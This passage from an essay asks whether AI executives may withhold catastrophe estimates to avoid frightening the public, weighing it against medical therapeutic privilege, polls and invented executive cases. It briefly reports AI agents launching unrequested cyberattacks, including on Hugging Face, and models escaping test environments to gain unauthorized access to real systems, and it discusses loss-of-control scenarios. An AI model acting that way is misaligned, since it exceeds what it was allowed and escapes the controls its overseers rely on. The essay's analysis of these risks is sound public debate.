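Amodei does come near the public-fear reason in one phrase, when he calls the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling," meaning that holding the belief could help bring about the disaster. That harm would come from the belief itself, a little like a nocebo effect. But he is describing certainty, and telling people that the chance of catastrophe is 25% also tells them that the chance of avoiding it is 75%.

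In early 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained on a podcast that constant talk about the end of the world was scaring people away from investing in AI, including in work that would make it safer. Huang thinks the warnings are wrong and is asking other people to stop making them, so he is unlike the executive in the comparison with therapeutic privilege, who hides something he believes.

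No leader of a major AI company seems to have said explicitly that he expects a serious risk of catastrophe and keeps quiet about it to avoid scaring people. This is only weak evidence that none of them does so, because admitting it would itself scare people. Doctors who hid cancer diagnoses could admit it in Donald Oken's survey without their patients finding out. An anonymous survey of AI executives might produce similar admissions, but for now, avoiding public fear is a possible defense of silence that no leader is known to have used.

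Other motives are better documented. Hendrycks's account suggests embarrassment, and the guests at the dinner with the elected official seem to have been protecting their credibility. An executive may have more than one of these motives, and may find it easier to believe he is sparing the public than to admit to himself that he is afraid of sounding like a crank.

### One week in September 2026

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people and can design its own successors. He also wrote that the people building AI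 believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his account, researchers can see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems.

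The Associated Press, in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios counted 110 million views, a safer description because one person can view a post several times.

The next day Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

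Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, also warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

These posts make September a useful test of frankness about AI risk, because they mainly spread news of what insiders believed. Coxon's critics complained that he gave no proof or specific examples, and Hubinger gave a number without showing how he had reached it. Hinton, Musk and Amodei had given comparable estimates long before, but Axios attributed the uproar to millions of people learning that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. A leader may mention a belief on a podcast without most of the public hearing about it.

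That weekend Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for AI companies to slow down how quickly they make their models more capable. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, on targets including the AI platform Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

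His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to do whatever others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed a slowdown, at least in principle.

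In January Amodei had recommended limited rules and written that stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger." In September he cited such evidence. He therefore seems to have changed his position because he saw the danger differently, rather than because he had changed his mind about how much the public could bear.

### What the polls recorded

Polls from June through September appear to show a sharp rise in fear. In early June, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about 63% of American adults in a Politico poll from September 13 to 15 saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. By the end of the month, 73%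 of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*.

But an earlier poll spoils this picture. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that when YouGov asked Americans about this for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. If the polls measured the same thing, fear would have halved by June and then more than doubled by September. It is much more likely that the questions and the samples explain most of the differences:

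| Source | Date | Sample | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmarterArticles, citing Yahoo and YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity |
| Jain | May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% thought extinction because of AI was likely |
| The Express Tribune, citing Politico | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 US adults | 17% called destruction "almost certain," 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one |
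| Quinnipiac University | Published September 30, 2026 | US adults | 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned about human survival |

The fairest comparison for June's 27% is probably the 37% who called the risk of extinction significant or almost certain, since someone who sees a moderate risk may not think extinction likely. The two figures still come from different questions. Concern is also different from perceived likelihood, because people can be very concerned about a disaster they think improbable if it would be bad enough.

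Quinnipiac's polls allow a better comparison because the pollsters asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. So the warnings did not noticeably turn people against AI in their own lives, although the question did not cover extinction.

Concern was also rising before Coxon's post. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about AI ending the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Later YouGov surveys found that this concern grew during 2025. In August, three weeks before the resignation, McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that general worry about AI was still rising, with jobs a major cause among the young. If a poll in late September shows more fear than one in 2023, the increase may have happened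 at any point in those three years.

Many people who thought AI might end humanity did not treat it as a top issue. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's report listed AI among their two most important issues. 25% thought extinction likely but left AI off the list, or about 13 of every 14 voters who thought extinction likely. Some may have said "likely" without meaning it, and others may have meant it but thought voting would not help.

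This makes it hard to argue that an executive's silence would keep the public calm. About a quarter of voters already held the frightening belief in June and were going about their lives. The executive could reply that hearing a stranger's guess is less frightening than hearing the person in charge of the problem confirm it and add that there is no plan. That is plausible, but none of these polls compares the two.

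### Therapists and their anxious clients

Axios called the reaction to Coxon's and Hubinger's posts an "online panic," referring to alarm and argument on the internet, not to people fleeing or hoarding without thinking.

Therapists have described distress in more detail. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (2026) draws on a New York Times interview with Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist. She said that fears about AI had become a regular part of her workday, that she had never seen an existential threat like it in her career, and that even clients outside the technology industry were affected. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, wrote in the Deseret News about "techistential dread," by which he meant unease about whether new technology will help or hurt people.

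These accounts show that some people are suffering, but not how many or exactly why. Silicon Valley therapists presumably see an unusual number of people who work with AI or know someone who does. Wilkes's dread includes worry about lost opportunities, and an executive hiding his views on extinction would not relieve that worry. Some clients might also have been just as anxious about something else.

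KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reports that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI. The figure comes from Thriveworks, a therapy company with a financial interest in finding anxious people. Anxiety about AI includes worries about jobs, schools and fake videos as well as extinction. Thriveworks' therapists recommend journaling, challenging negative thoughts and spending time on human experiences, which are remedies for ordinary worry rather than for the grave harm that courts require before a doctor may withhold information from a patient.

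The warnings could still be causing serious harm that this evidence misses. If they drove one American adult in 10,000 into a mental health crisis, more than 25,000 people would be affected, but a poll of 2,064 adults would probably not include any of them. Researchers would have to look for such cases in weekly records from hospitals and crisis lines, much as Fang and colleagues used Swedish records to study the week after a cancer diagnosis.

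### The missing control group

Even good records would not be enough to show that the warnings caused a crisis. Unlike the researchers in the REVEAL trial, nobody in September 2026 kept the news from a randomly chosen group. People who missed it probably follow the news less and may differ in other ways that affect their anxiety.

A rise in fear that month could have come from what AI leaders said, from what their models had done, or from both. Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano gave their warnings within days of one another, and Amodei published his essay just before or during the Politico poll. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Americans were also unhappy about AI's effects on jobs and power bills.

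The difference matters for the comparison with medicine because, if the escaped agents frightened people, an executive could not have prevented that fear just by hiding his opinion about extinction. He would have had to hide the incident too.

Pollsters could have narrowed down the possible causes by asking the same question in the first week of September and again on, say, September 10. This would have ruled out slow trends and Amodei's essay, though it could not have separated the effect of Coxon's words from that of Hubinger's. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* looked at British opinion after that week's warnings, but a comparison over time still has no control group.

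In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, without making them less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence that warnings raise concern. It does not measure how much distress they cause, because reading a few headlines in a survey is a much milder experience than learning that the head of alignment at a leading company thinks you may be dead in ten years.

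### Irresponsible or overdue

Some critics thought the warnings were wrong and so should never have been made. Hamiel (2026) in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* calls Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and blames the atmosphere inside AI companies for it. Ball in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else and that people should challenge it. Others, including Serazio (2026) in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, suspect that the warnings are marketing, though Coxon denied that his post was a stunt.

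If Hamiel is right, the public was frightened for nothing, which is a real harm. But he objects to the belief itself, so an executive who holds that belief can't use his objection to justify silence. An executive who agreed with Hamiel would think the warning false and would have nothing to hide. If critics like Hamiel are right, hearing both the claim and the rebuttal protects the public best, and Hamiel could not have rebutted Coxon if Coxon had kept quiet.

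A stronger criticism is that Hubinger gave a frightening number in a short post to an audience that mostly did not know how AI researchers use such numbers. Axios explains that a 10% estimate can be shorthand for great uncertainty inside a laboratory, but to outsiders it sounds more like a measured failure rate. Hubinger also did not suggest anything readers could do. Many observers thought the post was a communications disaster, especially because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

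Gardels raises a different worry in his title, that admitting danger makes the public more anxious. He gives no figures for this, but it fits the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. Leaders who hope that frankness will calm people are probably mistaken, at least in the short run. But there are other reasons to be frank, just as a surgeon mentions a risk of paralysis without expecting the patient to feel better.

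People who thought the warnings were overdue stressed that the danger concerned everyone. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing did not know how to make it safe. Passengers would be terrified, but few would want him to wait until after they landed to tell them. Stanciuc credited Hubinger with describing the state of his own work honestly instead of pretending that the company had the problem under control.

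Both sides have a point because they are mostly judging different things. Hubinger could have explained how uncertain his estimate was, what Anthropic was doing about the risk and what he wanted governments to do. Amodei did much of this a few days later. That is a reason to prefer essays to short posts, but it doesn't show that Hubinger should have kept his estimate from the public.

### What people wanted done

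The polls taken after the warnings give some idea of what frightened people want. In the Politico poll, 48% preferred to pause AI development because AI was already "good enough," and 31% to continue. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards even if they delayed progress. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans favored slowing AI but not stopping it.

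These answers suggest that the public can still think about AI risk. Most people wanted roughly what Amodei had just asked for, and several senior figures in the industry agreed with him. But the people polled gave considered answers at a screen, and a frightened crowd or legislature might act less sensibly.

Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in AI leaders, including 45% who had none at all. In the Politico poll, about half thought that leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. These findings are compatible, because people can think a leader is sincere and still not trust him, particularly if he keeps building a product he says may kill them. Without an earlier figure for trust, it is impossible to tell whether the leaders' frankness about the risks raised or lowered it.

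Amodei had feared in January that careless warnings would turn AI risk into a partisan issue, and there are some signs of this. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares opinion in 2023 with opinion in September 2026 and stresses the increase among liberals. But the partisan gap is modest so far. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, even though Trump has dismissed such warnings. Among Trump voters, 44% supported a pause, a larger share than the share of all Americans who supported continuing.

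Politicians responded within days. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and he invited other senators to a briefing on its dangers. He argued that "the very people building this technology" admit that it could threaten humanity's future, an argument he could not have made if they had all kept their fears to themselves.

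The companies have also tried to shape the response. Amodei's September essay called on governments to make other leading AI companies admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had promised to do. In late September, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies stood to gain from the alarm. Alexander says the most popular suspicion is "regulatory capture," in which a few big companies use safety rules to shut out everyone else. He rejects it, partly because the leaders giving these warnings gave the same ones before they had AI companies. Voters can judge that dispute only because the leaders have made their fears and proposals public.

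## Applying the medical test to an executive's silence

No AI leader seems to have given public fear as a reason for silence, so testing that reason requires invented cases. The four used here are chief executives of large AI companies, each of whom privately puts the chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe at 15%. Each worries about their own company's models as well as their rivals', and the estimate affects how fast they train new ones. The figure is in line with *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which uses 15% as the chance of catastrophe if a country races to build superintelligence, based on surveys of AI researchers.

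- Ames tells interviewers that the technology is safe.
- Boyd avoids the subject in public but tells governments everything she believes and why.
- Cole spends six weeks preparing an explanation and a plan, then publishes his estimate with them.
- Dunn states her estimate plainly but does not press it on people who don't want to hear it.

Suppose Ames, Boyd and Cole all say they stayed silent to avoid frightening people. The table applies the six conditions for withholding a risk from a patient to each of them. An executive who meets condition 1 needs an excuse for silence, and would have one if they also met the other five.

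| Condition | Ames | Boyd | Cole, for six weeks | Dunn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Duty to disclose | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably, and she fulfills it |
| 2. Harm from the disclosure itself | Partly | Partly | Partly | Nothing to excuse |
| 3. Grave harm | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Nothing to excuse |
| 4. Assessed for each individual | No | No | No | Nothing to excuse |
| 5. Doesn't rely on fear of refusal | Doubtful | Probably | Yes | Nothing to excuse |
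| 6. Evidence for the claim | None | None | None | Nothing to excuse |

The entries for condition 2 are marked "partly" because the news itself could make people anxious and push a few into a crisis, but lost customers and stricter laws would come from what people decided after hearing it.

Nobody can assess a whole population one by one, so an executive might call condition 4 unfair. But that is a reason to doubt that the privilege can cover a whole population. If the news would seriously harm one person in 10,000, silence would also keep it from the 9,999 people it would not seriously harm.

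### Ames, Cole and Dunn

Ames would be in the wrong even if he had no duty to volunteer his estimate, because he says the opposite of what he believes. Even the old Hawaii case gives him little help. Frances Nishi testified that the heart specialist told her husband he had nothing to worry about and would be "just as good as new." Her lawyers cited two rulings that a doctor who calls a procedure safe may have given a warranty, but only to argue that the doctor should have told her the risk. Marumoto dismissed the point because Paul Nishi had denied that his doctors promised him anything, and he did not hold that the privilege covers false assurances.

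Cole's six-week delay is closer to staged disclosure than to withholding. The AMA tells doctors who are considering a delay to consult the family, colleagues or an ethics committee about the harms of delaying. Cole could likewise ask outside advisers whether he needs six weeks. He should also announce at the start that he has serious concerns and will publish them on a set date.

Cole's delay becomes much harder to defend if his company releases a powerful new model in the fourth week. People who would have objected to the release would hear the warning too late, like a patient who learns of a surgical risk after the operation. Cole would have to postpone the release or publish sooner.

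Dunn respects people who would rather not know, much as a doctor respects a patient's decision to waive disclosure. But if she puts her estimate on an obscure web page and never mentions it again, hardly anyone will learn it. She should share it when someone asks and when it matters to a public decision, such as a vote on an AI safety bill.

### Boyd's private briefings

Boyd's case is the hard one because her briefings achieve much of what public disclosure is meant to achieve. The governments she has briefed can inspect her company, regulate it or shut it down. They are the ones best able to damage her business, so it is hard to suspect her of staying silent in public for profit.

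The executive might compare herself to a doctor who tells a relative instead of the patient. But Robinson meant a relative who could consent for the patient, and Marumoto held that a wife could not consent for her competent husband. In support, he quoted an 1889 Maryland ruling that a husband could not deny his wife an operation for cancer.

By Marumoto's reasoning, Boyd has a stronger case than a doctor who tells a patient's wife, because a government can refuse a dangerous technology on its citizens' behalf, much as a parent or guardian can decide for a child. But adult citizens, unlike children, can decide for themselves, and in a democracy they choose the officials who act for them. If Boyd warns only the officials, voters can't tell whether the officials ignored her. She also can't brief every government, and some of those she does brief may not be accountable to their people.

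Boyd might also point out that patients can choose someone to hear bad news for them. Citizens have done something similar to a limited extent through California's SB 53, which requires AI companies to give officials some risk summaries in confidence. But the law also requires companies to publish others, so it hardly shows that Californians want to leave the whole subject to officials.

In a 1942 article that Marumoto quotes, Hubert Winston Smith told surgeons to give the family the full facts, partly because relatives know how the patient tends to react. Boyd could similarly make better use of her briefings by asking public health officials whether an announcement would do serious harm and how to reduce it. Their answers might give her the evidence she lacks, or help her prepare a public statement as Cole does.

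Whether Boyd may stay silent therefore depends mainly on condition 1. Because her estimate affects how fast the company trains new models, she probably owes the public at least its substance. Someone who thinks companies are accountable only to elected governments will disagree.

### Why the old, broad privilege doesn't help

A defender of silence might reject the six conditions as too strict and prefer the Hawaii rule of 1970, which let doctors withhold whatever would harm a patient's "total care and best interest." The most useful line for this defender comes from Watson v. Clutts, a 1964 North Carolina case that Marumoto relied on. The court held that when a doctor's duty to do what is best for the patient conflicts with "a frightening disclosure," that duty should ordinarily come first.

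The public-fear reason seems to fail even under this rule:

1. The broad privilege let a doctor withhold a risk for the good of a patient whose condition he had assessed.
2. An executive who cites public fear has not assessed the people he says he is protecting.
3. Part of the reaction he fears is opposition to his product, which is not an injury to them.
4. So the broad privilege does not cover his silence.

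Marumoto's opinion supports the first premise, because he wrote that each case depends on its own facts. The heart specialist, Alfred Hartwell, testified that "each person is different" and then described Nishi's fear and high blood pressure. The medical standard Marumoto drew from this testimony concerned a patient "highly apprehensive of his condition," not patients in general.

The third premise is less secure, because the Hawaii wording could be stretched to cover a refusal. An executive who expects AI to cure cancer could say that public opposition would harm the public's own best interest. But Hartwell's primary duty was to Nishi, while a chief executive's is normally to the company, so there is less reason to trust him with that judgment. Even without the third premise, the second is enough to defeat his claim.

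In 1970, most American courts judged a doctor's disclosure by medical custom, so a doctor who followed a general custom of silence could win without invoking therapeutic privilege. An executive could not appeal to custom in the same way, because silence is not the custom among AI leaders. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

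If the argument works, a critic can grant the executive the old rule of therapeutic privilege and still reject public fear as a reason for silence. That rule has weakened. In *Arato v. Avedon*, Arabian (1993) wrote for the California Supreme Court that an instruction calling it a doctor's "primary duty" to do what is best for the patient was "clearly a misstatement of governing law." But the argument defeats only one excuse for silence and doesn't show that an executive has a duty to speak.

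### The public has no treatment to refuse

Arato v. Avedon also illustrates a strong objection to the whole comparison. Miklos Arato, a 42-year-old electrical contractor in California, had surgery in 1980 for a failing kidney, and the surgeon found cancer in his pancreas. Arato died a year later. His family sued his doctors for not telling him how few people survive pancreatic cancer. The family argued in part that he would have put his affairs in order had he known, and that because he didn't, his business failed and they lost money on real estate and taxes.

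The court rejected this part of the claim because a doctor is not a patient's financial adviser. The duty to disclose protects decisions about treatment, not every decision the news might affect. If a doctor owes a dying man no more than that, an executive who isn't offering anyone treatment can't owe the public information on the same basis.

This objection weakens the comparison more than any other. Because of it, a critic can't base an executive's duty to speak on informed consent and needs a separate argument, such as the duty to account for imposing a grave risk. But an executive who makes this objection can't also claim the privilege. Arabian added that a doctor's position of trust still forbids misrepresenting the patient's condition. Like that duty, Ames's duty not to mislead the public doesn't depend on a treatment choice.

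The public also has a political choice to make. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and there is "strong public buy-in." Roussel and colleagues report that in the institute's polling, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe. Public opinion on this would mean little if developers hid their fears.

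### A forecast is not a diagnosis

Arato's doctors knew he had cancer but could only forecast how long he would live. They said they told him that most people with pancreatic cancer die of it and that his would be incurable if it came back. They did not tell him that only about 5 to 10% of patients live for five years. His surgeon thought he was too anxious to hear the figures. His chief oncologist, Melvin Avedon, said that such patients wanted the truth but not "a cold shower."

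Arato had ticked a box on a form to say he wanted the truth. But the doctors said that in more than 70 visits, he and his wife never asked how long he had to live. The jury found he had been told enough, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It reasoned that survival statistics are an unreliable guide to one patient's fate, and refused to require doctors to give them in every case.

An executive's 15% estimate is far less reliable than a survival rate, so he has a good case for leaving out the number. But Arato's doctors had told him that he would probably die if the cancer returned. An executive who followed their example would say that he sees a serious chance of catastrophe, explain why he can't measure it, and answer people who ask for more. The estimate's unreliability therefore limits what he must say, but it doesn't justify Boyd's saying nothing in public.

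Scientists also publish frightening forecasts that may turn out to be wrong. On January 29, 2025, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued a notice about an asteroid 40 to 90 meters across that could have devastated a city. *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of a collision at 1.3%. The estimate rose to 3.1% in mid-February, then fell as astronomers observed more of the asteroid's path. By February 24 it was 0.004%, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

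The astronomers had advantages that the executives lack. Three groups calculated the odds independently, and new observations soon resolved the uncertainty. They also had a rule, set in advance, to issue a warning if an asteroid of that size had at least a 1% chance of impact. AI companies could adopt a similar rule by agreeing beforehand on which test results they must announce, so that no executive has to decide while frightened or worried about sales.

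Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth’s Defenses* quotes Patrick Michel, a scientist on a European asteroid mission, who said that deflecting this one would have left no room for error. Even the astronomers had not really told the public this, because "we were pretty sure the risk would be removed." Boyd has that excuse only if she expects her 15% to shrink soon.

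A forecast can also frighten people more than it should. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people at a Harvard event about a book that predicts superintelligence will kill everyone. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, nobody raised their estimates and 20% lowered them.

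These people had chosen to attend, and the survey asked about a future in which nobody holds AI back. Still, the results suggest that newcomers change their views easily, so executives should explain their uncertainty. The results give them little reason to stay silent, because many in that audience already thought the risk was far above 15%. Hearing Dunn's lower estimate might have reassured some of them.

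### News that people can do little about

The asteroid might have hit Lagos or Mumbai, and nobody in either city could have deflected it. IAWN announced the danger anyway, partly so that governments could prepare. A warning about AI likewise works mainly through governments.

Roussel and colleagues describe what followed the warnings of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures. The statement on extinction followed in May. In October, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, and in November, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in England. Britain and the United States then set up AI safety institutes.

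They think the warnings triggered this response, but the order of events can't prove it, since officials could also see how fast AI was improving. The gains were also fragile. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that government job cuts in early 2025 removed most federal employees who worked on AI. Even so, listeners are not powerless.

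This objection mostly limits how an executive should speak. He has less reason to press the news on someone who can't use it than a doctor has to warn a patient before surgery, which supports Dunn's restraint. He should also say what he wants people to do, as he presumably would under Cole's plan.

### Bad policy and a faster race

Fear could also lead a government to ban useful AI, or to build dangerous AI faster. An executive who says AI could kill everyone is also saying it could be extraordinarily powerful, and some officials may decide their country must have it first. Rendall and colleagues discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should race to stay ahead, partly so that it could later slow down and make AI safe without falling behind. They also warn that talk of a race could push China into one.

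This objection also weakens the comparison. A patient who refuses an operation mainly risks her own health, which is why a doctor may not count refusal as a harm. A government that reacts badly could endanger everyone, so condition 5 does not apply in the same way. That danger is probably the best reason for reticence, but it is a different reason from sparing the public the effects of fear.

Roussel and colleagues offer a partial reply. In their model, two countries each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 to a country, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both countries suffer a harm, C. A country that races improves its odds of winning but, if it wins, has a 15% chance of losing control.

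Suppose the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty about the technology is low. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| Cost of losing control (C) | What each country does |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Races, whatever the other does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if the other pauses, races if it races |
| Above about 8.9 | Pauses, whatever the other does |

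A country would keep to a mutual pause if it thought losing control was twice as bad as winning was good. A warning can make a pause more likely if it makes leaders take the harm of losing control more seriously, but it makes a pause less likely if it makes victory look more valuable. If W were 0.7 instead of 1, the lower threshold would be about 0.8 instead of 1.6.

Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants a moratorium, but they concede that there currently seems to be little room for one. They also leave for later work the question of what happens if the two countries disagree about the cost. Such a disagreement could matter a great deal if an American executive frightened voters at home without convincing Chinese officials.

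Silence doesn't remove the danger of a race either. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and that much of the American lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry. They add that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder to debate the risks publicly. Boyd's private briefings could even start a race, because officials would learn how powerful AI may become without voters who might want to slow it down being told.

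An executive who worries about an AI race can stress that every country would lose if AI escaped human control, and avoid promising that the winner will dominate the world. If he expects a harmful ban, he can argue against it in public. To justify saying nothing, he would need evidence that his warning would make a race or a bad law more likely than his silence would.
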